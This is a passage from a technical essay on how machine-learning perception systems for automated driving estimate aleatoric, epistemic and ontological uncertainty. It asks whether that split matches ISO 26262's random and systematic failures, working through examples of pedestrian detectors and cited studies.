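These quantities can be equal in special cases but generally differ. For the pedestrian detector, the training labels might come from hurried annotators and the evaluation labels from careful ones, so the second quantity would be larger than the third. The word "epistemic" also has several meanings. It can mean the reduction in predictive uncertainty that unlimited data would bring, the uncertainty about the parameters, or the mutual information. Two networks with different parameters can make identical predictions, so uncertainty about the parameters need not make the predictions about pedestrians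 uncertain.

Researchers disagree even on the definition of epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman equate it with the reducible part of total uncertainty, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes this.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from a decision instead. The user assigns a loss to each possible mistake, and the uncertainty is the lowest expected loss that any action achieves under the model's probabilities. If the loss is the squared error, the uncertainty is the variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, the uncertainty is the entropy. The reducible part is how much further data would lower the expected loss, which depends on how the developer will collect the data and retrain the model.

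The choice of loss function can matter a great deal for a car. Suppose that missing a pedestrian has a loss of 100 and braking for nothing has a loss of 1. If the probability of a pedestrian is 0.5, the best action is to brake, with an expected loss of 0.5. At a probability of 0.02, braking is still best, but its expected loss is 0.98. The expected loss of the best action peaks at a probability of about 0.01, where the entropy is only 0.08 bits. An alarm based on entropy would treat this case as nearly certain, even though the choice between braking and driving on is hardest there.

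This approach makes the meaning of the number explicit, but the model's probabilities can still be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore keep evaluation against outside data as a separate step. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) tries to combine the approach with this evaluation by including a bias term that compares the model with an external reference. Both methods still need outside data.

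### Ranking images with an imperfect estimate

Defenders of these estimates can reply that many uses need only a ranking. An estimate with no meaningful scale can still be useful if it is usually higher for images the network gets wrong. Jürgens and colleagues accept this and suggest it explains why evidential networks often detect unfamiliar inputs well.

The best evidence comes from choosing which images to label next. In experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues report, selecting images by mutual information produced more accurate models than selecting them by total entropy, even though mutual information tended to be a worse estimate of how far the model's uncertainty would eventually fall. They suggest that it succeeds because it approximates how much the next label will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, the relevant quantity when the developer adds images a few at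 a time. A manufacturer could reasonably use mutual information to decide which recorded road scenes to send to annotators, because a poor choice would waste money but not endanger anyone.

The advantage of the split is less clear for detecting errors. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how often a wrong prediction received a higher uncertainty than a correct one. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most methods scored within 0.014 of an ordinary single network. Two evidential methods scored considerably higher but classified less accurately, and their advantage disappeared when the researchers required similar accuracy.

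The researchers also tested whether the estimates were higher for images corrupted with effects such as noise and blur. The best method computed the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's internal representation in the network lies from those of the training images. It had an unfair advantage because the researchers followed its developers' procedure of tuning it on corrupted images, then tested it on images corrupted with the same severity. The advantage vanished at the next level of severity. Ensembles often did best with summaries other than the epistemic number. One of the strongest ensembles performed only as well as a single network when the researchers used its epistemic number.

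The Mahalanobis distance was nearly unrelated to the annotators' disagreement, as an epistemic measure should be. Its rank correlation with the entropy of an ordinary network was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore recommend combining two separate methods, each built for one kind of uncertainty, instead of splitting a single total into two. This approach is promising for a pedestrian detector, but the developer would have to show that the distance responds to unusual people and not only to blurred images.

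### Calibration when conditions change

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is easier to test because the test needs only labels. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The tester groups predictions with similar probabilities, finds the gap between the average probability and the observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. If a detector gives 1,000 image patches a probability of about 0.9 and 850 of them contain a pedestrian, the gap for that group is about 0.05.

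A detector can be well calibrated and still not be useful. If 2% of all patches contain a pedestrian, a detector that outputs 0.02 for every patch is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which patches contain one. Good calibration on one set of images is also weak evidence of good calibration on another set with different weather or cameras.

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested calibration on corrupted copies of their photographs. On ImageNet, mild corruption hardly affected calibration, and two methods improved. On CIFAR-10, the same level of corruption made the calibration of some methods much worse, including that of the ordinary network. The ability to rank errors stayed almost constant on ImageNet under the most severe corruption, when accuracy had fallen below 25%, but on CIFAR-10 it declined along with accuracy. The researchers suggest that the greater variety of ImageNet's training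 images may explain the difference.

Earlier work was more pessimistic. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared uncertainty methods under changes in the data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which they believed to be the first rigorous large-scale comparison of this kind. Mucsányi and colleagues count it among the studies that first drew attention to the lack of robustness, and their own CIFAR-10 results agree with it.

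The ImageNet results are encouraging for a manufacturer with a large and varied training set, but they do not replace tests on its own data. In 9 of the 13 tasks, methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so a method that did well on either might do poorly on road scenes. Corruption also changes only an image's quality. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so these tests do not measure how a detector's probabilities would behave with a kind of pedestrian absent from its training data.

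### Tests that labels make possible

An assessor can at least ask for separate calibration results for parts of the ODD such as night, rain and low sun, because good results in daylight could hide poor ones at night. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes a stricter test that also involves the epistemic estimate. The test groups images by the outputs of all the networks in an ensemble instead of by the average output. It then checks whether the variance of the outputs within each group equals their average squared distance from the observed frequency, as it should.

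For input B, five networks output 0.02 and five output 0.98, so the average is 0.5 and the variance is 0.23. If half of all patches with these outputs contain a pedestrian, the average squared distance is also 0.23, and the ensemble passes. If 80% contain one, the distance rises to 0.32. The excess of 0.09 is the square of the gap between the actual share, 0.8, and the average prediction, 0.5. The excess always equals this squared gap, so the test amounts to checking the average prediction within much finer groups.

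Hoarau proves that if an ensemble passes, the spread of its outputs gives no information about the label beyond what the average gives. Inputs A and B both have an average of 0.5, so a pedestrian would be present in half of the patches of each type. The developer might still use the epistemic part as a reason to collect more images like B, but it would not help the car decide whether to brake.

The test is also limited to yes-or-no questions, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble. Dividing each of ten networks' outputs into five intervals gives almost 10 million groups. Most would be empty, so a tester has to merge similar ones. In Hoarau's experiments on CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and a closely related method did well, and random forests did worst.

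A more serious limit is that an ensemble can pass while its epistemic estimate is zero. Suppose all ten networks output 0.02 for 10,000 patches, and 200 of these contain pedestrians. The frequency matches the average, so the ensemble passes, even if all 200 pedestrians are wearing costumes like the one in input C. A position paper by Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, which Hoarau discusses, explains why spread cannot reveal such errors. Methods that measure disagreement capture only the part of a network's error that varies between training runs and miss the bias that all the runs share.

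Withholding data can expose some of these shared errors. The developer of the runway detector could remove every snow-covered runway from the training set, retrain the networks, and check whether the epistemic estimate rises on the withheld images. The estimate should fall again when the networks are retrained with those images included. This applies the approach of de Jong and colleagues to a gap that matters for safety, and an assessor could set a pass mark in advance. But the developer can withhold only what the data set already contains, so the test could cover snow or wheelchair users but not an object that nobody thought to photograph.

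## What kinds of ignorance does the division leave out?

Developers can test a detector only against gaps they have thought of. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (Gansch and Adee, 2023) adds a third category, ontological uncertainty, to the aleatoric and epistemic ones to cover the other gaps. It is defined as "complete ignorance in the model of a relevant aspect of the system". Gansch and Adee are engineers at Robert Bosch, a car-parts supplier, and first presented the scheme at a conference in 2020.

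### Two planets and a third

Gansch and Adee apply the word "model" to everything a development organisation uses to represent the car and its surroundings, including engineers' ideas, diagrams and failure analyses as well as neural networks. An organisation can control only what its models represent, so Gansch and Adee trace uncertainty to models that are inaccurate or wrong.

One example is a universe thought to contain only two planets. An astronomer can calculate their future positions exactly from Newton's laws, or can use records of their past positions to estimate the probability of finding each one in a given region. In the probabilistic model, the uncertainty about a planet's position at a given moment is aleatoric, although Newton's laws would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty arises because the astronomer has made only finitely many observations, or because the planets are lumpy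 and the equations treat them as points. The astronomer knows about these shortcomings. Then the planets move in a way that contradicts both models, because a third planet is pulling on them. The possibility of such a planet, which neither model included, was the ontological uncertainty.

Gansch and Adee suggest as a rule of thumb that epistemic uncertainty concerns a model's accuracy, while ontological uncertainty concerns its correctness. They admit that the boundary between the two is blurred.

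They also apply the scheme to a camera that classifies objects as cars or pedestrians. In their analysis, the next object is a car with probability 0.6, a pedestrian with probability 0.3 and something unknown with probability 0.1, and this spread is aleatoric. For a real pedestrian, the camera reports "pedestrian" with probability 0.9, "car" with 0.005 and nothing with 0.045. They assign the remaining 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", which the camera never outputs, to represent their epistemic uncertainty about how well the classifier performs.

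The camera reports nothing for an unknown object with probability 0.7. These figures imply that unknown objects account for about 63% of the cases in which the camera reports nothing, although they are only 10% of all objects. (The printed probabilities for unknown objects add up to 0.9, but the missing 0.1 could raise this share to at most 66%.) A small allowance for the unknown can therefore matter a lot, but it is the analysts' belief, and the camera cannot calculate it.

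Gansch and Adee sort the remedies into four groups, following an older taxonomy of faults:

- Prevention avoids the uncertainty, for example by using a simpler design or restricting the ODD to motorways, where pedestrians are rare.
- Removal reduces it, through safety analysis during development and observation of cars in the field.
- Tolerance limits its effects, through overlapping sensors or networks that output an epistemic estimate.
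- Forecasting estimates how much uncertainty remains, so that the developer can decide whether to release the product.

Gansch and Adee would try prevention first. For epistemic uncertainty, they recommend observing further and refining the existing perception model. For ontological uncertainty, they recommend studying the domain more thoroughly and extending the model. They think tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because a system contains only the knowledge its developers put in, and they favour removing this uncertainty during use. Forecasting seems the hardest to carry out. They want developers to argue that the remaining ontological uncertainty is low enough, but their example relies on an assumed value of 0.1.

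### Uncertainty that enters with the data

Some uncertainty comes from causes that developers could list but often overlook because they assume the data represent the world accurately. Gruber and colleagues examine these causes from a statistical perspective and conclude that a simple division into aleatoric and epistemic parts does not describe them adequately.

A missing variable can make the aleatoric estimate too large or too small. Suppose turbulence shakes the runway detector's camera, and nothing in the image or the records shows when this happens. The noise variance is 4 square pixels in calm air and 14 in turbulence, and half the images come from each. The network learns the average, 9, so it overstates the uncertainty in calm air and understates it in turbulence, when the crew most needs a warning. Gruber and colleagues note that training may ignore such a variable even when it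 is available, because it does not improve the prediction itself.

Errors in the input also add to aleatoric uncertainty, because many different scenes can produce the same blurred image. A better sensor would reduce this uncertainty, as with the thermal camera.

Data selection can also distort the probabilities. Suppose half the dusk patches of a certain type contain a pedestrian, and annotators may skip patches they find unclear. They label 80% of the patches without a pedestrian but only 40% of those with one. If the developer discards the skipped patches, pedestrians appear in one third of the remaining ones. The network then learns a probability of 0.33 instead of 0.5, and collecting more data this way only reduces the uncertainty around the wrong value.

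Conditions can also change after training. A manufacturer may fit a new camera, or people may behave differently around automated cars. Randomly splitting images into training and test sets cannot reveal these changes, since both sets come from the same source. Gruber and colleagues therefore distinguish testing from deployment, where the true labels are usually unavailable when the network makes its prediction.

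Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list seven sources of uncertainty in perception, using pedestrian detection as their example. They propose Bayesian confidence measures for only one, the uncertainty about what the network has learned. The other six are the definition of a pedestrian, the coverage of the development data, the visibility of the scene, the sensors, the labels, and the difference between development and operation. For these they suggest other checks, such as counting disagreements between annotators or testing how occlusion affects the results.

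### How label noise changes class

Label noise shows how one source can belong to either class. Suppose a pedestrian is present in 2% of patches of a certain type, and annotators give the wrong label 5% of the time whether or not there is a pedestrian. Gruber and colleagues show that a network trained on such labels learns the true probability, plus the probability of a false "pedestrian", minus the probability of a false "no pedestrian". Here that is

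0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 − 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.068

With enough data, all ten networks in an ensemble would output about 0.068. The entropy formula would then give an epistemic part near zero and an aleatoric part of 0.36 bits, compared with 0.14 bits for perfect labels. More patches labelled the same way would not change these values. For a developer who treats the data set as fixed, the label noise is aleatoric.

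Now suppose the developer has three people label every patch and takes the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, the error rate falls from 5% to about 0.7%. Networks retrained on these labels would output about 0.027, and the aleatoric part would fall to 0.18 bits. Relabeling the same photographs would therefore reduce uncertainty that was counted as irreducible under the formula.

Gruber and colleagues classify the bias from label errors as model uncertainty, a part of epistemic uncertainty, even though a larger sample would not reduce it. Their classification depends on the purpose of the model. A wrong label is an error to correct if the model is meant to predict whether a pedestrian is present, but if it is meant to predict what a randomly chosen annotator will write, variation in the labels is part of the outcome and remains aleatoric.

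Majority voting records a two-to-one vote as a certainty and discards the disagreement that marks an image as ambiguous. A developer who keeps all three answers can train the network on that disagreement. Gruber and colleagues warn that calling aleatoric uncertainty "irreducible" draws attention to sample size, so developers may forget that they can also redesign the data.

### The specification gap

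Relabelling corrects departures from the annotators' instructions, but the instructions themselves may be wrong. Czarnecki and Salay give a working definition of a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither in a vehicle nor riding. This definition excludes someone on the kerb who is about to step out. If all the annotators apply it correctly and the network reproduces their labels with complete confidence, the network is perfectly calibrated and its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are both zero. Yet the car will not slow down for the person on the kerb unless another component detects them.

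The aleatoric and epistemic parts describe the spread of predictions about y, which is whatever the annotators were told to record. Neither formula has a term that measures the specification gap, which is the difference between that label and what the car needs for safe driving.

The gap is hard to close because nobody can write a complete definition. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) notes that people can define a category such as "pedestrian" only partly by rules and also need examples, which is why developers turn to machine learning. But a specification helps in safety work because it covers untested cases, possibly infinitely many, while a training set is a finite list. Training can make a network correct for that list without showing that the list expresses the right requirement.

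Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, writes a safety requirement as a contract. For every input i that satisfies a set of assumptions A, the output M(i) must satisfy a set of guarantees G:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

"Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as G, so Burton would have developers state which features make someone a pedestrian, at what distance and degree of occlusion the system must detect them, and how many misses in a row it can tolerate. The limit on consecutive misses is needed because a detector can meet an average requirement of 99% over 10,000 frames and still miss a pedestrian in 100 frames in a row. At 30 frames a second, the car would go 3.3 seconds without detecting the person in front of it, and at 50 km/h it would travel 46 metres in that time.

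A requirement may also be missing altogether. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, and uses potholes as an example. If the description of the intended function does not require the car to adapt to bad road surfaces, engineers following ISO 26262 will not count a failure to do so as a malfunction, so they will derive no safety requirement for potholes and build no mechanism to handle them.

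Werling and colleagues also write that distinguishing aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is "not crucial", because engineers can use probability theory to include both in a risk estimate. This is reasonable for uncertainties that someone has identified, but the estimate will omit any that no one has identified, such as the pothole.

Disagreement between annotators can expose an unclear definition, and Czarnecki and Salay recommend measuring it. Agreement is weaker evidence that the definition is right. Gruber and colleagues cite a study in which experts assigned survey answers to occupations. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of the answers, while pairs from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. The extra agreement came from rules shared within each institute. A manufacturer that trains all its annotators together may get consistent labels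 that repeat the same misunderstanding.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) observes that safety requirements are scattered across regulations, operating procedures, incident reports and experts' unwritten expectations. It proposes using large AI models to draft requirements from this material. People would then review the drafts, and formal checks would test them for consistency. This could recover an overlooked requirement from an old incident report, but it would probably miss a hazard that no document or expert has described. Doubt about whether the requirements are complete concerns the safety argument and is part of assurance uncertainty.

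### Is ontological uncertainty only extreme epistemic uncertainty?

A critic could object that the third category is unnecessary. Discovering the third planet removes the astronomer's ignorance, so the ignorance was reducible, and reducible uncertainty is epistemic. Gruber and colleagues' definition supports the objection, since it counts all uncertainty that is not aleatoric as epistemic. The objection is hard to fault as a matter of definition.

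A stronger claim is that the epistemic estimate already covers ontological uncertainty. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020) expresses a common expectation that an object absent from the training data will produce high epistemic uncertainty. Whether it does depends on what a calculation inside the model can reveal.

The division leaves out any hypothesis that the model gives a prior probability of zero, because under Bayes' rule no data can raise that probability. Suppose someone has flipped a coin 1,000 times and assumes that its bias never changes. Their epistemic uncertainty about the next flip is close to zero. If someone else then swaps the coin, that uncertainty does not rise, because the model contains no hypothesis in which coins are swapped. Similarly, every setting of θ in the pedestrian detector splits its probability between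 "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Mutual information measures how much these splits differ, so it cannot reflect uncertainty about a category that all of them lack.

The bias that all training runs share is another obstacle. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, divide epistemic uncertainty into five sources, of which the first two make up this bias:

- the limits of the chosen type of model
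- the bias that training introduces
- the particular data set collected
- random choices during training
- a change between the training data and later data

An ordinary deep ensemble varies only the random choices. It cannot calculate the shared bias, because it has no access to the truth.

An error that all the networks share can even be counted as aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose all five runway networks place the edge 4 pixels too far left on runways with painted shoulders, where the true noise variance is 9. The average squared error in training is 9 + 16 = 25, so the aleatoric estimate comes out at 25 and the epistemic estimate is near zero. Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern when they trained an ensemble on artificial data. Where the true curve was hard to learn and the data had almost no noise, the ensemble fit the curve poorly but gave a high aleatoric estimate and a low epistemic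 one.

Hoarau replies that a model can still be trusted locally if it passes his calibration test. This is a reasonable qualification to Jiménez and colleagues' claim, but the test needs labels, which don't exist for a type of road user that nobody has considered.

The calculation sometimes helps, because networks may happen to disagree about a strange object, which raises the epistemic estimate. Czarnecki and Salay also suggest a novelty detector that tries to reconstruct each image and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of novelty. Such methods can detect that an image looks unusual, but they would probably not react to a police officer waving traffic through a red light, because the officer looks like any other pedestrian. The networks would be right to output "pedestrian", but they have no category for the gesture.

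*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that richer measures of uncertainty could make models better at recognising when they lack knowledge. For example, the "car or pedestrian" entry in Gansch and Adee's analysis expresses doubt between two categories without assigning half the probability to each, but it still refers only to categories that the analysts listed. A developer could add an "unknown" output, but would have to train it on examples that someone chose.

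The critic is therefore right that ontological uncertainty is reducible, but a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty is not evidence that ontological uncertainty is low. Someone has to notice the officer's gesture in a field report, or in a search for what ISO 21448 calls unknown hazardous scenarios. Once the developer has added a category for traffic gestures and collected examples, the remaining uncertainty about them is epistemic in Gansch and Adee's sense, and an ensemble might detect it.

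## Does the division match ISO 26262's random and systematic failures?

ISO 26262 divides failures into random hardware failures and systematic failures, which resembles the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty and random failures both involve chance that developers seem unable to remove, while epistemic uncertainty and systematic failures both have causes that someone can find and correct. If the two divisions were equivalent, a manufacturer could use an ensemble's estimates of the two uncertainties in procedures that car makers already follow.

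### From a hazard to an ASIL

Engineers rate each hazard on three scales, summarised in *A Framework to Handle Uncertainties of Machine Learning Models* (Vasudevan, Abdullatif and colleagues, 2022). Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries), exposure from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (highly probable), and controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (uncontrollable). A table in the standard converts the three ratings into an ASIL. A hazard with a zero on any scale needs no ASIL. For other hazards, the table assigns ASIL D when the three digits add up to 10, C for 9, B for 8 and A for 7. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

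Suppose the hazard is that a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. The injury could be fatal (S3), and a car in a city often has people in front of it (E4). If an attentive driver could usually brake in time, controllability might be C2, which gives ASIL C. Without a driver, controllability is always C3, as Vasudevan and colleagues note, and the hazard is rated ASIL D. Engineers assign this level to a safety goal, such as "brake for pedestrians in the road". Every requirement they derive from the goal inherits the level, including the requirements on the pedestrian detector.

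None of the three ratings, including exposure, measures how likely the detector is to fail, so the ASIL sets the required rigour before anyone knows how reliable the detector is.

### Rates for hardware, methods for software

For random hardware failures, the ASIL determines a numerical target. For ASIL D, the usual target is that such failures should violate the safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour, or less than once per 100 million hours. A million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would accumulate 300 million hours, so the target would still allow almost three such failures a year. The standard also sets a minimum share of hardware faults that safety mechanisms must catch or make harmless.

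ISO 26262's target of 10⁻⁸ per hour for an ASIL D system covers only random hardware failures, so a crash caused by a design error does not count towards it. Vasudevan and colleagues interpret the target too broadly when they give it as the limit for any catastrophic event.

Software has no such target because programs do not wear out. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) points out that ISO 26262 deals with both random and systematic failures in hardware design but only with systematic failures in software design. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and would not uncover the design problems behind the failures. Its example is a race condition, in which two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time.

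Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, lists methods for designing, checking and testing a program. At each ASIL, a method is highly recommended, recommended or neither. For instance, running independent versions of a function in parallel has no recommendation at ASIL A and B, is recommended at C and is highly recommended at D. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki say these recommendations rest on the principle that adequate rigour in development can reduce the remaining risk from software failures to an acceptable level. The principle does not require measuring the remaining risk.

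### Five ways to miss a pedestrian

If the translation were right, random hardware failures would coincide with high aleatoric estimates and systematic failures with high epistemic ones. To test this, the table lists five causes of a missed pedestrian. The last three are inputs A, B and C from the ten-network example.

| Cause of the miss | Closest class in ISO 26262 | Aleatoric estimate (bits) | Epistemic estimate (bits) |
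|---|---|---|---|
| A particle flips a bit in the chip's memory | Random hardware failure | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| The network finds the pedestrian, but a faulty line of code then discards the box | Systematic failure | Low | Low |
| A: ambiguous figure at dusk | Systematic failure | 1 | 0 |
| B: crouching person, a rare posture in training | Systematic failure | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| C: unfamiliar costume | Systematic failure | 0.14 | 0 |

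The flipped bit, or single event upset, is a standard example of a random fault in electronics and is unrelated to noise in the image. The network would still compute its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but with a damaged parameter, and neither formula has a term for such damage.

The dusk figure shows that high aleatoric uncertainty does not make a failure random. After training, the network's parameters are fixed, so the same image produces the same output (leaving aside hardware faults and methods such as Monte Carlo dropout that deliberately add randomness). Suppose the car brakes only when the output exceeds 0.6. The output for A is 0.5, so the car does not brake, however many times an engineer replays the image. If half of 1,000 such patches contain a pedestrian, chance determines which ones do, but the detector misses all 500.

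Such a miss also fits the standard's definition of a systematic failure, because removing its cause requires a design change, such as adding a thermal camera.

The White Paper objects that all machine-learning models are "stochastic by nature" and so have random errors as well as systematic ones. Training does involve random choices, but it happens once, in development. The manufacturer then copies the finished network into every car, so if those choices turn out badly, the result is a design error that the whole fleet shares.

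A second objection is that errors on the road do occur at some frequency. Suppose the detector always misses wheelchair users who are half hidden by parked cars, and never misses anyone else. A car that meets one such person in every 500 hours of driving averages 0.002 misses per hour. Near a hospital, where it meets one in every 50 hours, it averages 0.02. The network is the same in both places, so the rate differs only because the car meets these people more often near the hospital.

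A faulty line of code also fails at a rate that depends on the inputs, and Salay and Czarnecki accept that ordinary software has an error rate in this sense. A failure is therefore not random merely because it has a frequency. A chip's failure rate also depends on its surroundings, because heat shortens its life. But chips in different cars mostly fail independently, whereas copies of a network fail on the same inputs.

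This difference affects what redundancy can achieve. ISO 26262 lets engineers split a strict requirement between redundant elements with lower ASILs, provided the elements are independent. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) describes this splitting as ASIL decomposition. A second chip helps against a flipped bit, but a second copy of the same network would miss the same wheelchair user as the first. A different network also helps little if it was trained on the same images.

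### Where the analogy with systematic failures breaks

Input B best supports translating "epistemic" as "systematic". The developer collected too few images of crouching people, every copy of the network has the same weakness, and better data would correct it. Input C has the same kind of cause and the same remedy, yet its epistemic estimate is zero. The faulty line of code is also systematic, but the network's uncertainty estimates do not reflect it because the code acts on the network's output. A high epistemic estimate also does not imply a failure, since the average output for B may still be on the right side of the braking threshold.

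Learned components also differ from the software that ISO 26262 was written for. When ordinary software fails systematically, a programmer can find the faulty line, correct it and show that the rest of the program has not changed. When a network misses a pedestrian, every line of code may be correct. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) finds that the fault may instead lie in places such as the training set, the learning algorithm or the network's structure. It concludes that some of these faults are new but that they cause the same kind of failure as most software faults, an incorrect output for some input. On this view, the standard's existing failure analysis still applies.

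That conclusion is reasonable for the analysis of effects, but it makes correction sound easier than it is. Salay and colleagues note that retraining on the same data can produce a different network, and that this makes it hard to debug a network or reuse an earlier safety assessment. A developer who retrains the detector to fix its error on input B may introduce new errors on other inputs.

Testing reveals another mismatch. Salay and Czarnecki explain that a hardware component may have a very low but nonzero error rate, whereas each failed software test is serious and needs careful assessment at every ASIL, because programmers can eliminate any software error on a known input. A detector that is right on 99% of 10,000 test images still leaves 100 failures to assess, and some of these cannot be eliminated. If two image patches taken at dusk look identical and only one contains a pedestrian,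 a network given no other information must get one wrong.

A learned component is therefore treated as software but, like hardware, has a residual error rate. Salay and Czarnecki propose that the ASIL should determine the highest acceptable error rate, and that fault-tolerant design should handle any remaining excess. They do not give a rate for any ASIL, and the standard's hourly targets cannot be used because they apply to a different kind of event.

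The misses in A, B and C may not count as failures under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning behaviour. If the network does what its developers built it to do, the miss is a functional insufficiency and falls under ISO 21448. According to Gansch and Adee, engineers had treated uncertainty as a residual risk of hardware failure and had not considered it as a general lack of knowledge throughout development, which helps to explain the gap.

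Errors of a learned component resemble systematic failures in three respects: they are repeatable, all copies of the component share them, and only a change to the design or the data removes them. This is true whether the uncertainty behind them is aleatoric or epistemic. The two kinds of uncertainty divide this one class of errors only imperfectly, and neither corresponds to random hardware failures.

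### Counting the methods that still apply

If learned components belong with systematic failures, developers need methods to control those failures, but the methods in Part 6 were written for programs. Salay and colleagues examined how many of these methods can be used for machine learning. In the standard's first edition, from 2011, they counted 75 software techniques, of which 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture. They assessed the 34, assuming that developers would use machine learning only inside individual units.

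They sorted the techniques into three groups. Some work without modification, mostly because they treat the component as a closed box. Examples are testing at the boundaries of the input range and injecting faults, which a tester can do by breaking connections in a network or changing its parameters at random. Others need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, reviewers read the code step by step, which they cannot do with a neural network. About 40%, or roughly 14 of the 34, do not apply at all. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no meaning for a trained network.

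About 40% of the techniques did not apply, regardless of how strongly the standard recommended them. Most of the highly recommended techniques that remained usable were relevant to the lower ASILs, so the result is worse than average for a pedestrian detector at ASIL D.

Salay and Czarnecki's later assessment looked for the reasons. It covers 83 methods from the same edition and asks how many verification and testing methods depend on two things that learned components often lack. One is a complete specification. The other is interpretability, meaning that a person can understand how the component works. Their score for each ASIL is

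S = Σ C(m) R(m) / Σ R(m)

where the sums run over the methods m, C(m) is 1 if the method can still be used and 0 if not, and R(m) is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one. A score of 1 would mean that nothing is lost. The table gives the averages over the four ASILs.

| Situation | Verification | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can interpret the component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
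| Specification available, but people cannot interpret the component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without interpretability, three quarters of the weighted verification methods no longer apply, but testing is almost unaffected. A neural network that detects pedestrians has neither a complete specification nor an interpretable structure, so it can score no higher than the lower value in each column, which is 0.26 for verification and 0.52 for testing.

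These figures measure applicability, not safety. Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues (2019), in *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262*, object that such counts do not show how effective the remaining techniques are against the new kinds of fault. A method might be easy to apply to a network but find very little. They also point out that a developer may omit a step if there is a sufficient argument that it is unnecessary, so an inapplicable method does not by itself prevent compliance. Both assessments used the edition that the 2018 one replaced, and the exact counts may differ for the 2018 tables.

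Salay and colleagues recommend that the standard define each requirement by its purpose. The rule about variable names exists to make a program clear to reviewers, so the standard could instead ask for accepted ways of increasing clarity. They also recommend keeping machine learning out of the architecture. A network that steers directly from camera images has no separate units for lane detection and planning, and any internal structure may change completely when the developer retrains it.

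Salay and Czarnecki go further and draft new requirements. One would require developers to show that a programmed component could not do the job before using a learned one. They argue that "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can be specified precisely enough for a program, unlike "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". Another names both types of uncertainty and would require developers to analyse and quantify them in the data set: aleatoric, such as the effects of sensor noise, and epistemic, such as differences between the training and test data.

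The proposal would use the two terms to guide work on the data, not to classify failures. This is a more plausible role for them than the attempted translation. But the proposal includes no method for the calculation and no pass mark, and it has no force unless ISO adopts it.

### A framework that claims compliance

Vasudevan and colleagues propose using the uncertainty estimates while the car is driving. During development, the manufacturer would follow ISO 26262's usual order of design, implementation and testing. On the road, an evidential network would supply an uncertainty value with each output. A monitor would use this value and the network's confidence to decide whether to leave the system in control, hand over to the driver or switch to a fail-safe mode. The framework gives the driver time to take over.

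Vasudevan and colleagues use the example of a lane-keeping system for speeds up to 60 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. They described how the parts would fit together, but did not train a network, choose limits for the monitor or test whether a handover would come soon enough. At 60 km/h a car covers 167 metres in 10 seconds, so if the driver needed that long to take over, the uncertainty would have to rise well before the car reached the difficult stretch of road.

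The framework also has the weaknesses of the uncertainty estimates it relies on. Jürgens and colleagues found that the values from evidential networks have no quantitative meaning, so a developer who uses them has no principled way to set the limit. An error made with low uncertainty, as with input C, would not trigger a handover.

Vasudevan and colleagues overstate their case when they say their approach is always better than working with worst-case assumptions. A car that slows down for every object of a certain size protects a pedestrian in a strange costume, while a car that slows down only when its network's uncertainty estimate is high may not. The first car will be slower and more annoying to ride in, but its safety does not depend on the estimate being right.

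The claim of compliance also has little support. Vasudevan and colleagues cite the finding that 40% of the methods do not apply, but they do not say what should replace them. They also modify the hazard analysis so that the monitor's actions reduce the severity of a hazard during operation. Under ISO 26262, engineers rate a hazard without counting the safety mechanisms they plan to build. A monitor can therefore help to meet the requirements of ASIL D, but it cannot lower the hazard's rating to ASIL B.

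ISO 26262 has a place for an uncertainty estimate even if aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't correspond to random and systematic failures. Part 6 already lists plausibility checks and external monitoring among its mechanisms for detecting errors, and an uncertainty monitor could be another. The developer would then have to show how many dangerous errors the monitor catches, which Vasudevan and colleagues did not attempt.

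### The next edition

The 2018 edition remains in force, and ISO confirmed its software part in 2024 (ISO, 2018). Work on a third edition is well advanced. ISO (2026) lists a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 8, which covers supporting processes, opening on 14 October 2026. DIN's *Road vehicles* entry lists Part 2, which covers safety management, as the same type of draft.

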